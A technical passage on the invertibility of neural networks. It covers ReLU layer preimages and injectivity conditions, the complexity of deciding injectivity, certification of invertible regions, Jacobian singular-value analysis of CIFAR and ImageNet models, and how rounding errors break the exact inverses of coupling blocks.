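Few engineers build their classifiers from invertible blocks. An ordinary classifier may still preserve all the information in some inputs while losing most of it in others, depending on its weights. Most available tests are for ReLU networks. These networks are linear within each of many regions of the input space, so linear algebra and linear programming can give exact answers.

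### Equations and inequalities

A ReLU layer with n inputs and m neurons computes

y = ReLU(Ax + b),

where each neuron has one row aᵢ of the matrix A and one bias bᵢ. If a neuron's output is positive, the ReLU left its value unchanged, so the input satisfies the equation aᵢ · x + bᵢ = yᵢ. If the output is zero, we know only that aᵢ · x + bᵢ ≤ 0. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x) outputs 3 only when x is 3, but it outputs 0 for −1, −50 and every other negative number.

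The preimage of y is the set of inputs that satisfy these equations and inequalities. It is convex and has flat sides. It can be a single point, a larger bounded set such as a line segment, or an unbounded set.

The leaky ReLU avoids the problem because it multiplies negative values by a small factor instead of removing them. A layer that uses it is injective whenever the columns of A are linearly independent. But Behrmann and colleagues (2018) point out that this only replaces exact invariance with near-invariance, so the inverse may be unstable.

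### A test for one layer at one input

Behrmann and colleagues determine which kind of preimage an output has in four steps:

1. Collect the rows with positive output. If their rank is n, the equations have exactly one solution and the preimage is a single point.
2. Otherwise, find the undetermined directions, which are the directions perpendicular to all of these rows. They form a space of some dimension k.
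3. Project the remaining rows, whose outputs are zero, onto this space. If there are k of them or fewer, the preimage is unbounded.
4. If there are more than k, check by linear programming whether every open half-space of the k-dimensional space contains at least one projected row. If so, the preimage is bounded, and if not, it is unbounded.

Behrmann and colleagues call a set of rows "omnidirectional" if every open half-space contains at least one of them. An open half-space is everything strictly on one side of a flat boundary through the origin.

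If we move from a point of the preimage in an undetermined direction d, the equations continue to hold. If some remaining row has a positive product with d, its neuron's value rises steadily and eventually exceeds zero, which takes us out of the preimage. With omnidirectional rows this happens in every such direction, so the preimage is bounded. Without them, there is a direction in which none of these neurons' values rise, so the preimage extends infinitely in that direction. Whether the preimage is bounded depends on which outputs are positive, but not on how large they are.

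A computer cannot check the infinitely many half-spaces one by one, but it can look for positive weights, adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of the projected rows zero. If such weights exist and the rows span the space, the rows are omnidirectional. Finding the weights is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves quickly. The weights exist when zero lies inside the convex hull of the rows. Behrmann and colleagues assume that zero never lies on the edge of the hull, where their program could give the wrong answer.

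### An example in two dimensions

A ReLU layer with weight rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) and no bias outputs ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

The input (1, 1) gives the output (1, 1, 0). The two rows with positive output have rank 2, and their equations are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, so the preimage is a single point.

The input (−1, −1) gives (0, 0, 2). The only equation is now x₁ + x₂ = −2, which leaves the direction (1, −1) undetermined. The products of this direction with the remaining rows are 1 and −1. These have opposite signs, and weights of one half each make them cancel, so the preimage is bounded. It is the line segment from (−2, 0) to (0, −2), since going past either end would make x₁ or x₂ positive.

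Without the third row, the input (−1, −1) gives (0, 0) and there are no equations. Two rows cannot be omnidirectional in two dimensions, so the preimage is unbounded. It is the whole quadrant where neither coordinate is positive.

Inequalities alone can sometimes determine an input. With all three rows, only the input (0, 0) gives (0, 0, 0), because no other point satisfies x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. But this works only because the boundaries of the three inequalities meet at one point. If the third neuron has a bias of −1, its boundary moves and the preimage of (0, 0, 0) becomes a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Behrmann and colleagues consider such coincidences very unlikely in a trained network, so in practice a single-point preimage requires n independent rows with positive output.

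### Preimages in a network trained on MNIST

Behrmann and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. The network had two ReLU layers, with 3,500 and 784 neurons, and a final layer with 10. They made the first layer this wide so that about 784 of its neurons would often have positive outputs. For each test image, they then classified the preimage of the first layer's output.

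With fewer than 723 positive outputs, every preimage was unbounded. Between 723 and 784, some preimages were bounded and others unbounded. With 784 or more, Behrmann and colleagues assumed that the equations determined the image completely. The same layer can therefore be invertible at one image and not at another. The threshold of 723 is specific to this network's weights, but the threshold of 784 comes from the number of pixels, since 784 unknowns need 784 independent equations.

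Pixel values have a limited range, so the valid images in any preimage form a bounded set, even if the preimage itself is unbounded. For images, then, whether the preimage is bounded matters less than how different its valid images look. In initial experiments, preimages were bounded only when the equations determined the image so closely that any remaining change was imperceptible. Larger preimages can contain images of different digits, and one can search for them by adding the pixel limits to the inequalities.

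The test is harder to interpret for later layers because it covers every possible input to a layer, including inputs that the earlier layers cannot produce. A large preimage may contain only one input that they can produce. But if the preimage at every layer is a single point for a given image, the output of the last layer determines the image.

### When a layer is injective everywhere

Testing one image at a time cannot establish that a ReLU layer is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same output. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact condition for injectivity in layers without biases, and *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) extends it to layers with biases and to limited sets of inputs. A neuron with weight row aᵢ and bias bᵢ is active at x if aᵢ · x + bᵢ is positive or zero. The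 layer is injective on the whole input space exactly when the weight rows of the active neurons span that space at every x.

To prove that this is sufficient, suppose that x and x′ have the same output, and consider a neuron that is active at their midpoint. If its value there is positive, its value is also positive at x or x′, and since the outputs are equal, it must be positive and equal at both. If its value at the midpoint is zero, it must be zero at both x and x′, since otherwise the neuron would output a positive number at one and zero at the other. In both cases, the neuron's row is perpendicular to x − x′. If the rows of the neurons active at the midpoint span the space, x − x′ must be zero.

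The condition is also necessary. If the active rows at some x do not span the space, some direction is perpendicular to all of them. A small step in that direction leaves the active neurons unchanged, and the inactive neurons stay below zero, so the output does not change.

Knowing whether a layer is injective without its biases does not settle whether it is injective with them. Puthawala and colleagues claim that a layer with biases is injective exactly when its neurons with non-negative bias would form an injective layer if their biases were removed. A layer with one input x and the outputs ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − x) is a counterexample. It is injective, because subtracting the second output from the first gives x − 1. But only the second neuron has a non-negative bias, and removing that bias leaves ReLU(−x), which is not injective.

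### How wide an injective layer must be

A ReLU layer with n inputs needs at least 2n outputs to be injective on the whole space. Without biases, a neuron that is active at x is inactive at −x, except when its value is exactly zero. Each of the two points needs n active neurons, so the layer needs 2n in total. Biases do not change this, because their effect becomes negligible far from the origin. A layer that outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) achieves this minimum, since subtracting the second from the first returns x.

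Layers with random weights have to be wider. If a layer has n inputs, 2.1n outputs and independent Gaussian weights, slightly more than n neurons are active for a typical input vector, but injectivity requires at least n to be active for every input vector. Puthawala and colleagues constructed a vector that usually activates fewer than n by scaling each row of the weight matrix to length 1, adding the rows and reversing the sign of the sum. When they gradually blended this vector with MNIST digits, some of the resulting images had the same output as infinitely many others.

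They also proved that, as the layer grows, the probability of injectivity tends to 0 if there are at most 3.3 outputs per input and to 1 if there are at least 10.5. Other mathematicians later conjectured a sharp threshold at about 8.34. Maillard and colleagues instead used methods from statistical physics to predict a threshold near 6.7 in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023). In *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, Xie (2026) proved that a sharp threshold exists and that it is at least 4 and below 7, which rules out 8.34. His numerical estimate is 6.698, or about 5,250 neurons for an MNIST image. These results describe a layer before training changes its weights.

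On a bounded set of inputs, a layer can be injective with far fewer neurons. An earlier paper by Haider and colleagues, *Convex Geometry of ReLU-layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (2023), notes that if every row has length 1 and every bias is at least r, all the neurons are active at every input of length up to r. The ReLU then has no effect on these inputs, so n independent rows are enough. The midpoint argument also works on any convex set of inputs, including the cube of images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Haider and colleagues use this to test trained layers. For given weights and a given set of inputs, they estimate how far the biases can fall before the active rows fail to span the space at some input. A layer whose biases stay above that limit is injective on the set.

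For convolutional layers, Puthawala and colleagues give a sufficient but not necessary condition for injectivity. The test places the filters at every position where they fit inside a small patch. If the resulting rows satisfy the spanning condition for that patch, the layer is injective on the whole image. They also examine normalisation. Batch normalisation preserves injectivity after training, because it then rescales each feature by fixed amounts. Layer normalisation calculates the mean and spread of each input and removes them, so it loses information unless the network stores those two numbers.

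Doubling the width at every layer would be impractical, since twenty layers would multiply it by about a million. But a network can be injective even if some of its layers are not. For example, a second ReLU layer that multiplies by the identity matrix is not injective on all inputs, but it leaves the non-negative outputs of the first layer unchanged. Puthawala and colleagues prove that after an injective layer, a random linear map can, with probability one, reduce the features to 2n + 1 numbers without causing collisions, where n is the number of inputs. The network therefore needs only about twice as many features as inputs. This shows that injective networks of this size exist, but an ordinary classifier usually reduces its features well below that number.

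### How hard it is to decide

One input at which the active rows fail to span the space is enough to show that a layer is not injective, but showing that it is injective requires ruling out every such input. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that deciding whether a layer is injective is coNP-complete. No algorithm can therefore solve the problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

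Their proof translates a graph problem into a ReLU layer. Each node of the graph has a number, and one node is fixed at zero. Each arrow between two nodes becomes a neuron that outputs the difference between their numbers if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If the arrows with positive outputs connect all the nodes, we can start from the fixed node and work out every number. If they leave the graph in separate pieces, we can shift all the numbers in one piece slightly without changing any output. The layer is therefore injective exactly when no ordering of the numbers disconnects the graph, and deciding whether such an ordering exists is hard. The layer has no biases, so the proof does not depend on the mistaken claim about them.

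Froese and colleagues also give an algorithm for layers without biases whose running time grows as (d + 1)ᵈ, where d is the number of inputs, times a polynomial in the size of the problem. It searches for a region where the active rows do not span the space. At each step it picks a neuron to treat as active, and by a theorem about convex sets it needs to try at most d + 1 candidates. Each choice adds an independent row, so the search is at most d steps deep. The factor (d + 1)ᵈ is 64 for three inputs, but it has about 2,270 digits for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

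These are worst-case results, and many individual layers are easy to test. For example, a layer with fewer than 2n neurons is never invertible on the whole space. The problem is at least as hard for deep networks, and Froese and colleagues left open its exact complexity even for two layers.

### Certifying a region

Showing that a network is invertible on a region around one input is often enough for a practical guarantee. Cui and colleagues do this for several layers at once by turning their definition of local invertibility into a search for the two points in the region that have equal outputs and are farthest apart. If the distance between them is zero, the network is invertible on that region; otherwise, the search has found two different inputs that the network maps to the same output.

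They write this search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's value z before the ReLU lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. Its output v is ReLU(z) exactly when some t, equal to 0 or 1, satisfies

v ≥ 0,  v ≥ z,  v ≤ z − l(1 − t),  v ≤ ut.

If t is 1, the second and third conditions force v = z. If t is 0, the first and last force v = 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. The program contains two copies of the network, one for each point, and requires their outputs to be equal. The solver maximises the largest difference between the points in any coordinate. It can discard groups of on/off patterns when the bounds rule out any improvement on the best pair so far, so tight bounds save time. To find the largest region, Cui and colleagues repeat the search with different radii,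 halving the range of possible radii each time.

They also compute a second radius, within which no other point has the same output as the centre. The two radii differ for the function f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1), which is zero up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and then falls. Around x = 0.4, the function is invertible within a radius of 0.4, because a larger radius would include points below zero, which all have the same output. But the nearest other point with the same output as 0.4 is 1.6, so the second radius is 1.2. The second radius is never smaller than the first, but two points within it can have the same output as each other if neither is the centre.

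For a random network with one input, two layers of ten neurons and one output, the radius of invertibility was 0.157 around −1.8, 0.322 around −1 and 0.214 around −0.3. The second radius around −1 was 0.553.

The other examples are models of physical systems. The Brusselator is a pair of equations for an oscillating chemical reaction, in which each state has only one possible past. In a simulation that advances in discrete time steps, a state can have more than one possible past, and the same can happen in a network trained to imitate the simulation. The method found the invertible region around a state of such a network, and this region was smaller when the time step was longer.

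For the Van der Pol oscillator, another standard model, Cui and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two layers of 32 neurons and two outputs. It was invertible within 3.082 of the origin in each coordinate, which covers the whole training range of −3 to 3. They then compared it with nine copies from which they had removed 40 to 60% of the weights. Within the same radius, the original network's output determined the output of every copy. Each copy's output also determined the original's, within a radius that varied from 2.65 to 4.55 between copies.

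The method also works for ResNets, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so ordinary neurons can represent the skip connection. In practice, the method is limited because numerical solvers enforce equations only up to a small tolerance. If the inverse is very unstable, two distant inputs may have outputs so similar that the solver treats them as equal.

Cui and colleagues left classifiers and convolutional networks to future work. Brouwer's theorem rules out certifying a whole image classifier, so the method would have to certify the body instead. Image classifiers are also much larger than these examples. The program needs two binary variables for each input and two for each hidden neuron, which comes to 132 for the Van der Pol network and 10,136 for the two ReLU layers of the MNIST network. In timing tests on random single-layer i-ResNets, with a limit of 30 minutes per run, the number of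 inputs affected the running time more than the number of neurons did. This is a particular disadvantage for images, which have many inputs.

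## Measuring inverse stability by local linearisation

An invertible network may still have an unstable inverse. Local linearisation measures this instability near one input using the singular values of the Jacobian. It requires much less computation than certifying a region, and researchers have applied versions of it to ImageNet models. However, the result holds only close to the chosen input.

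### The procedure

1. Choose an input and a layer of the network.
2. Compute the Jacobian of that layer's output with respect to the input. Automatic differentiation, the technique that also supplies gradients during training, computes it exactly up to rounding.
3. Compute the singular values of the Jacobian.
4. Subtract the number of non-zero singular values from the number of input coordinates. The result is the number of invariant directions, along which a very small step leaves the output unchanged.
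5. Take the reciprocal of the smallest non-zero singular value. This is the largest factor by which the local inverse can enlarge a small error in the output.
6. Repeat the calculation for many inputs and report the distribution of the results.

Step 4 needs a threshold, because rounding turns exact zeros into tiny positive numbers. A common rule treats a singular value as zero if it is smaller than the product of the largest singular value, the larger dimension of the matrix and the machine precision. For a matrix with 32,768 rows in single precision, the threshold is about 0.4% of the largest singular value. A direction whose singular value is just below the threshold would count as invariant, although it may only be unstable. In double precision, the threshold is less than one part in a hundred billion of the largest singular value.

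Step 6 is necessary because the same layer can be stable at one image and unstable at another. A median does not show the worst images, and the maximum over a small sample is weak evidence about them. If none of 50 randomly chosen images exceeds a given amplification, then at 95% confidence, up to about 6% of all images could still exceed it.

The choice of layer can change the answer completely. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, analyse an idealised problem in which the inputs of two classes follow bell curves of equal width, so that only the distance r from the decision boundary matters. The score that minimises cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is αr, where α measures how well separated the classes are. A sigmoid turns this score into a probability. The score has slope α everywhere, but the slope of the probability is α/4 at the boundary and falls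 rapidly on both sides.

With α = 2 and r = 5, the slope is 2 for the score and about 0.00009 for the probability. Recovering r from the score therefore halves an error, while recovering it from the probability multiplies the error by about 11,000. The sigmoid alone causes this instability, so to test whether the body of a classifier has a stable inverse, we should measure the features it produces and leave out the head.

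### Why the calculation is exact for a ReLU network

As long as no neuron switches on or off, a ReLU network computes a linear map plus a constant. The inputs that share one pattern of active neurons form a linear region, which is convex and has flat sides. Behrmann and colleagues (2018) write the network on such a region as

F(x) = Ax + b.

For a network with three weight matrices, the region's matrix is

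A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁,

and longer networks continue the pattern. D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. Multiplying W₁ by D₁ sets the rows of the inactive neurons to zero. If we want the features after a ReLU, the product ends with that layer's diagonal matrix.

A is the Jacobian at every input inside the region, so local linearisation is exact there. The formula also covers convolutional networks, since a convolution is a linear map. It implies that the number of non-zero singular values cannot exceed the number of active neurons in any layer, so counting active neurons is a quick check on step 4.

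For other activation functions, the Jacobian is a product of the same form (*A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning*, 2026). The diagonal matrices then contain the slopes of the activation function. For a curved function such as tanh, these slopes change from point to point, so the linear map is exact only in the limit of very small steps.

### How one inactive neuron can destabilise the inverse

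A ReLU layer with weight rows (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and (0, 1) and no biases has outputs ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₁ + 0.1x₂) and ReLU(x₂).

At the input (1, 1), all three neurons are active. The singular values are about 1.42 and 1.00, so the local inverse does not enlarge errors. At (1, −1), the third neuron is inactive, which removes its row. The two remaining rows are almost parallel, so the singular values become 1.42 and 0.071. The worst amplification rises from 1 to about 14. The preimage is a single point in both cases, so the preimage test does not distinguish the two inputs.

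At (1, −1), x₂ affects the output only through the term 0.1x₂ in the second neuron. To recover x₂, the inverse has to subtract the first output from the second and multiply by 10, which also multiplies any error in the difference. For example, moving the input by 0.50, from (1, −1) to (0.975, −0.5), moves the output by only 0.035, from (1, 0.9, 0) to (0.975, 0.925, 0).

Behrmann and colleagues prove a general version of this effect. Suppose the ReLU removes a row a that lies in the span of the M remaining rows, and the dot product of a with each remaining row is at most c‖a‖/√M in absolute value. Then the smallest non-zero singular value of the remaining matrix is at most c.

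The proof uses a step of length 1 in the direction of a. Each remaining neuron changes by at most c/√M, so the M neurons together change by at most c. But any step of length 1 within the spanned space changes the output by at least the smallest non-zero singular value, which therefore cannot exceed c.

In the example, the removed row (0, 1) has dot products of 0 and 0.1 with the two remaining rows. The lemma applies with c = 0.14, while the true value is 0.071. If a row lies outside the span of the remaining rows, removing it creates an invariant direction instead.

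Another lemma limits how stable the inverse can be after the ReLU. Let A have N non-zero singular values in decreasing order, and let the ReLU remove q rows, with q smaller than N. The largest singular value of the remaining matrix is at most the largest of A, and its smallest non-zero singular value is at most the (N − q)-th of A. In the example, N is 2 and q is 1, so the second bound is 1.42, far above the actual value of 0.071. Behrmann and colleagues think a network is very unlikely to reach this best case.

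Their bound on the smallest value is correct, but the proof has a gap because it assumes that a vector not perpendicular to a matrix's null space must lie inside it. When singular values are listed from largest to smallest, removing rows cannot increase the value at any position, and it reduces the number of non-zero values by at most q. The smallest non-zero value after the removal is therefore at position N − q or later, so it is at most the (N − q)-th singular value of A.

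The bound can be higher than the original smallest singular value because removing a row sometimes makes the inverse more stable. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) has singular values 1 and 0.1, so the worst amplification by its inverse is 10. If the second neuron switches off, only the singular value 1 remains and the worst amplification falls to 1. But the network is then invariant to the second coordinate, the direction in which the inverse was unstable.

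Adding another layer cannot repair the instability everywhere, because a weight matrix that compensates for the weak directions of one region may not suit the next, where different neurons are active. Behrmann and colleagues also point out that weight matrices with perpendicular columns do not prevent the problem. For example, a matrix whose three rows have length 0.816 and point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees has both singular values equal to 1 when all three neurons are active. At the input (1, 0), the third neuron is inactive and the singular values are 1 and 0.58. Inverting ten successive reductions of this size along the same direction would enlarge an error 243 times.

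### Two small CIFAR-10 networks

To test how strong these effects are in trained classifiers, Behrmann and colleagues built two convolutional networks, WideCIFAR and ThinCIFAR, for CIFAR-10. Neither had pooling, residual connections or batch normalisation, so the region formula applied directly. Each had six convolutional layers with 3-by-3 filters, followed by a layer of 512 neurons and the ten class outputs.

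| Convolutional layer | Stride | Channels in WideCIFAR | Channels in ThinCIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 2 | 64 | 32 |
| 3 | 1 | 64 | 16 |
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 32 | 16 |
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 32 |

After training for 100 epochs, they computed all the singular values at 50 test images and reported the medians. In WideCIFAR, the largest singular value grew over the first five layers, while the small ones shrank considerably. With each layer, the network therefore became more sensitive to some changes in the image and less sensitive to others, and the inverse became less stable.

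The sixth layer had far fewer non-zero singular values. Behrmann and colleagues attribute this to the combination of the strided convolution, which reduces the number of outputs, and the ReLU, which removes rows of the matrix. If the convolutions pad the borders of the image, this layer has 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 outputs. An input image has 3,072 values, so if more than a quarter of the outputs are zero, the mapping must be invariant along some input directions.

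The ReLU had little effect on the singular values of WideCIFAR, which were only slightly smaller after it than before it in layers 2 and 5. To find out why, Behrmann and colleagues checked the condition of the first lemma at layer 4 for one test image, where 5,120 rows remained. They looked for the removed row with the weakest correlation to the remaining rows, and c had to reach about 6 before every remaining row met the condition. Since even the largest singular value after the ReLU was below 2.5, a bound of 6 on the smallest is uninformative.

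They attribute this to redundancy. When a row is removed, some of the thousands that remain are correlated with it and preserve most of what it measured. ThinCIFAR has fewer rows, and its second layer showed a stronger effect.

ThinCIFAR also showed a trade-off between stability and invariance. Its number of non-zero singular values fell in layer 5, earlier than in WideCIFAR. The lost directions had the smallest singular values, so the condition number over the remaining directions fell. A lower condition number can mean that a network has discarded more information, so it is misleading unless the number of invariant directions is also given.

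These networks were small even for 2018, and they lacked the residual connections and normalisation that most later image classifiers use. Behrmann and colleagues left larger models to future work.

### i-RevNet's singular values

An invertible body has no invariant directions, so it cannot trade instability for invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues examined how the bijective i-RevNet distributes its sensitivity. They computed the singular values at one ImageNet photograph, which they describe as typical, and measured each one's share of the energy (the sum of the squared singular values). The 1,000 largest singular values accounted for 80% of the energy and the 10,000 largest for 97%. If all 150,528 were equal, any 1,000 of them would account for less than 1%.

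Near this image, the network therefore responds mainly to a small fraction of the possible changes to its input. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that inverting the network without the explicit formula would be difficult. They caution that thousands of directions are still too many to call the response low-dimensional.

The energy shares give only a rough idea of the worst amplification. If they apply to all 150,528 directions, the weakest 140,528 have 3% of the energy, and their root-mean-square singular value is about a sixtieth of that of the strongest 1,000. The condition number is then at least about 60, but it could be much larger. A singular value of one millionth would have no visible effect on the energy shares but would let an error grow by a factor of a million.

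### Estimates for larger models

The full Jacobian of the bijective i-RevNet is a 150,528 × 150,528 matrix. In single precision, it takes about 91 gigabytes for one image, so most studies of large models compute only part of the spectrum.

One option is to vary only the pixels in a small window of the image. Behrmann and colleagues recommend this for the early layers of ImageNet classifiers and report that the i-RevNet analysis also used it. The Jacobian then has columns only for the pixels in the window. This leaves out changes that spread across the whole image, so the worst amplification within the window is at most that of the full Jacobian, provided the full Jacobian has no invariant directions. This test can therefore reveal an unstable inverse but cannot show that an inverse is stable.

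Another option is to avoid storing the Jacobian J. Automatic differentiation can multiply J or its transpose Jᵀ by a vector in roughly the time it takes to run a few passes through the network. Power iteration, which i-ResNets use to limit the spectral norms of their convolutions, needs only these products to find the largest singular value of J.

The smallest singular value is harder to find. We can apply power iteration to sI − JᵀJ, where I is the identity matrix and s is at least the square of the largest singular value. The weakest direction of J is the strongest direction of this new matrix, but the other weak directions of J are nearly as strong, so convergence is slow. For example, if the largest singular value is 1 and the two smallest are 0.02 and 0.01, it takes about 7,700 rounds to shrink the component along the second-weakest direction tenfold relative to the component along the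 weakest. If J has invariant directions, the method converges to one of them rather than finding the smallest non-zero singular value.

When the body is invertible, we can instead run power iteration on the Jacobian of the inverse, which converges faster. In the same example, the two largest singular values of the inverse are 100 and 50. The component along the unwanted direction now shrinks fourfold in each round, so two rounds are enough to reduce it tenfold.

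The method that takes the least compute is to change the input in a few random directions and measure how far the output moves, but this tends to miss the worst direction. For example, if a network has 3,072 inputs and its Jacobian's singular values are all 1 except for one of 0.01, a random direction has only a tiny component along the direction with singular value 0.01. The output therefore moves almost as far as the input, and the inverse appears stable.

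Adding random errors to the output and inverting the result is more informative, because the inverse magnifies each error's component along the weak direction. In this example, the recovered input typically moves about twice as far as the output, but the worst output error moves it 100 times as far.

### Singular values in newer networks

Random vectors are much better at finding the strongest directions, because multiplying by the Jacobian enlarges precisely those components. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, used this to estimate the leading singular values of 26 pretrained image models. They summarise each spectrum by its effective rank,

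(σ₁ + … + σₖ)² / (σ₁² + … + σₖ²),

where k is the number of estimated singular values. Four equal singular values have an effective rank of 4, while 10, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective rank of only 1.6.

On ImageNet photographs, the effective rank ranged from 14.1 for ConvNeXt-Large, a model trained to predict labels, to 29.9 for SwAV, which was trained without labels. The three other models trained on labels scored between 14.9 and 18.7. Chung and Kim argue that a classification loss constrains the Jacobian only in directions that separate the classes. They also found that, on images of random noise, all 26 trained models had a lower effective rank than their randomly initialised versions, with the average falling from 30.9 to 18.4.

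In DINOv2, another model trained without labels, the effective rank dropped to 4 partway through the network and then partly recovered. Later layers can amplify a direction that earlier layers have weakened, but they cannot restore one to which those layers are invariant.

These figures measure how evenly a model responds along its strongest directions. They provide no evidence about the worst amplification, because the method does not estimate the smallest singular values. They also do not give the total number of directions to which a model responds, because the effective rank cannot exceed k.

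*Neural Expansion* (2026) reports an even sharper concentration in networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. Typically only 10 to 15 of the 3,072 singular values were clearly above zero, and the paper treats the remaining 99.5% as effectively zero. This category is too broad for analysing the inverse, because a singular value of exactly zero rules out an inverse, while a tiny one makes it unstable. Some exact zeros are unavoidable. One of the paper's MNIST networks, for example, reduces 784 pixels to 512 features, so it has at least 272 invariant directions whatever its weights are.

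A smaller experiment in *A Differential Manifold Perspective and Universality Analysis of Continuous Attractors* (2025) found that the singular values of a ResNet-18 trained to classify fruit fell into separate groups. The experiment covered only ten images per class shown.

Depth may explain part of this separation. In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) study products of random weight matrices with random rows set to zero, as in the formula for a ReLU region. They prove that the i-th singular value changes roughly like exp(γᵢL) as the number of layers L grows, with a smaller rate γᵢ for each successive singular value. The ratio between any two therefore changes exponentially with depth.

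Suppose each layer has 64 neurons, 32 of them active. By their formula, the 17th singular value then shrinks by about 30% per layer relative to the largest, and after ten layers the ratio is about one to forty. Behrmann and colleagues measured a decay with the same general pattern over the layers of WideCIFAR. But the theorem applies to random weights before training, with the inactive rows chosen independently of the weights. In a real classifier, the input and the weights together determine which neurons are active.

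### Limits of local analysis

The region formula is exact only until a neuron switches on or off, where the stability of the inverse can change abruptly. In the earlier three-neuron layer, all neurons are active at (1, 0.01) and, by the local analysis, the inverse does not amplify errors there. But the unstable region begins only 0.01 away. The input (1.05, −1) is about 1 away from (1, 0.01), yet their outputs differ by only 0.07, so recovering one instead of the other would produce an input error 14 times as large as the output error.

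The local analysis can also be too pessimistic. At (1, −1) it gives an amplification of 14, but this holds only for output errors of up to about 0.07 along the worst direction. A larger change would activate the third neuron, which measures x₂ accurately. Behrmann and colleagues recognise that a fuller analysis would have to follow the network from one region to the next, and leave this to future work.

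*Neural Expansion* measures how far from an input the linear map remains a good approximation. It moves each of 50 MNIST images along the singular directions until the cosine similarity between the true output and the linear prediction falls below 0.95. In an untrained network, this happens at a distance of 0.2 to 0.4 in every direction. After training, the distance is about 0.4 in the strongest directions and 1.2 in the weakest.

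The weakest directions determine how unstable the inverse is, but in those directions the linear map predicts almost no change, and a cosine similarity of 0.95 still allows the output to turn by 18 degrees. The true change could therefore be much larger than the predicted one and still pass the test. A better test for the inverse would compare the predicted and true changes directly.

Checking every input would not always be enough either, because distant inputs can have nearly equal outputs. For example, the map from x to (cos x, sin x), for x between 0 and 6.27, traces almost a full circle at constant speed, so its only singular value is 1 everywhere. But the two ends of the interval map to points 0.013 apart, so an output error of that size can move the recovered input by 6.27, about 475 times as far. The same can happen in any network that has more features than inputs.

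If the body is bijective onto the whole feature space, this cannot happen, and the Lipschitz constant of the inverse equals the largest local amplification over all inputs. The worst value in any sample of images is therefore only a lower bound on that constant. Searching for inputs with a smaller singular value can raise the bound, but it cannot prove that no worse input exists.

Singular values also don't show whether an unstable direction matters to a person, since the corresponding change to the image may be faint noise or may turn one object into another. For a network with 100 neurons in its first layer, the Jacobian at any MNIST image has at least 684 invariant directions. But Behrmann and colleagues had to search the preimage to discover that the network could not distinguish a particular 3 from altered versions that resembled a 6 and a 4.

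To judge an unstable direction, a person has to look at the images it produces, because the classifier's own decisions can't replace human judgement. In the MNIST networks of *Neural Expansion*, training increased the distance one can move along weak directions before the predicted class changes, but this is an improvement only if a person would still see the same digit. A large singular value is no better a guide, since Panahi and colleagues prove that sensitivity can be lowest at a decision boundary when there are three or more classes.

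## Numerical failure of the inverse and how to prevent it

A coupling block has an exact formula for its inverse, but a computer evaluates it with rounded numbers, which have about seven significant digits in single precision. An unstable inverse can amplify the rounding errors so much that a network fails to recover an image from the features it has just computed. Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found such failures in both generative models and classifiers, and compared several ways to prevent them.

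### The rounding-error bound

Suppose that F(x) = z in exact arithmetic, but that the computer obtains z + δ, where δ is the rounding error of the forward pass. If the inverse pass added no error of its own, the definition of the Lipschitz constant would give

‖x − F⁻¹(z + δ)‖ = ‖F⁻¹(z) − F⁻¹(z + δ)‖ ≤ Lip(F⁻¹) ‖δ‖,

where Lip(F⁻¹) is the Lipschitz constant of the inverse. The inverse pass does add a rounding error, δ₂, so the computer returns x̂ = F⁻¹(z + δ) + δ₂. By the triangle inequality,

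‖x − x̂‖ ≤ Lip(F⁻¹) ‖δ‖ + ‖δ₂‖.

Both rounding errors are hard to calculate for a deep network, and both depend on the network's stability. Each layer of the inverse pass can magnify the rounding errors of the layers before it, so an unstable inverse also increases δ₂. The forward error δ grows with the size of the features because floating-point rounding is relative. The rounding error of a feature near 1,000 is about a thousand times that of a feature near 1. A network that greatly enlarges its features can therefore reconstruct images badly even if the Lipschitz constant of its inverse is modest.

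### How eight blocks lose a number

Behrmann and colleagues illustrate the problem with an affine block that leaves x₁ unchanged and replaces x₂ with

0.1x₂ + 0.123456789.

The inverse subtracts 0.123456789 and divides by 0.1. One block causes no difficulty, but each further block moves the contribution of x₂ one decimal place to the right. After n blocks the second coordinate is

0.13717421 + 0.1ⁿ(x₂ − 0.13717421),

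where 0.13717421 is the value that the block leaves unchanged, rounded to eight places.

Near 0.137, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding can introduce an error of up to 0.75 × 10⁻⁸. Seven inverse blocks amplify this error to 0.075, and eight amplify it to 0.75, almost as large as the original input of 1. After eight forward blocks, the outputs for inputs 0 and 1 are only 10⁻⁸ apart, which is less than the spacing near 0.137, so no inverse can reliably separate them.

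Double precision postpones the failure to about the seventeenth block. In the 16-bit format known as half precision, it comes after about four.

The inverse of an additive block with the same shift only subtracts, so rounding errors add up instead of multiplying. After 100 additive blocks, x₂ has grown from 1 to about 13.3, and the reconstruction error is still below 0.0001.

### Lipschitz bounds for each block

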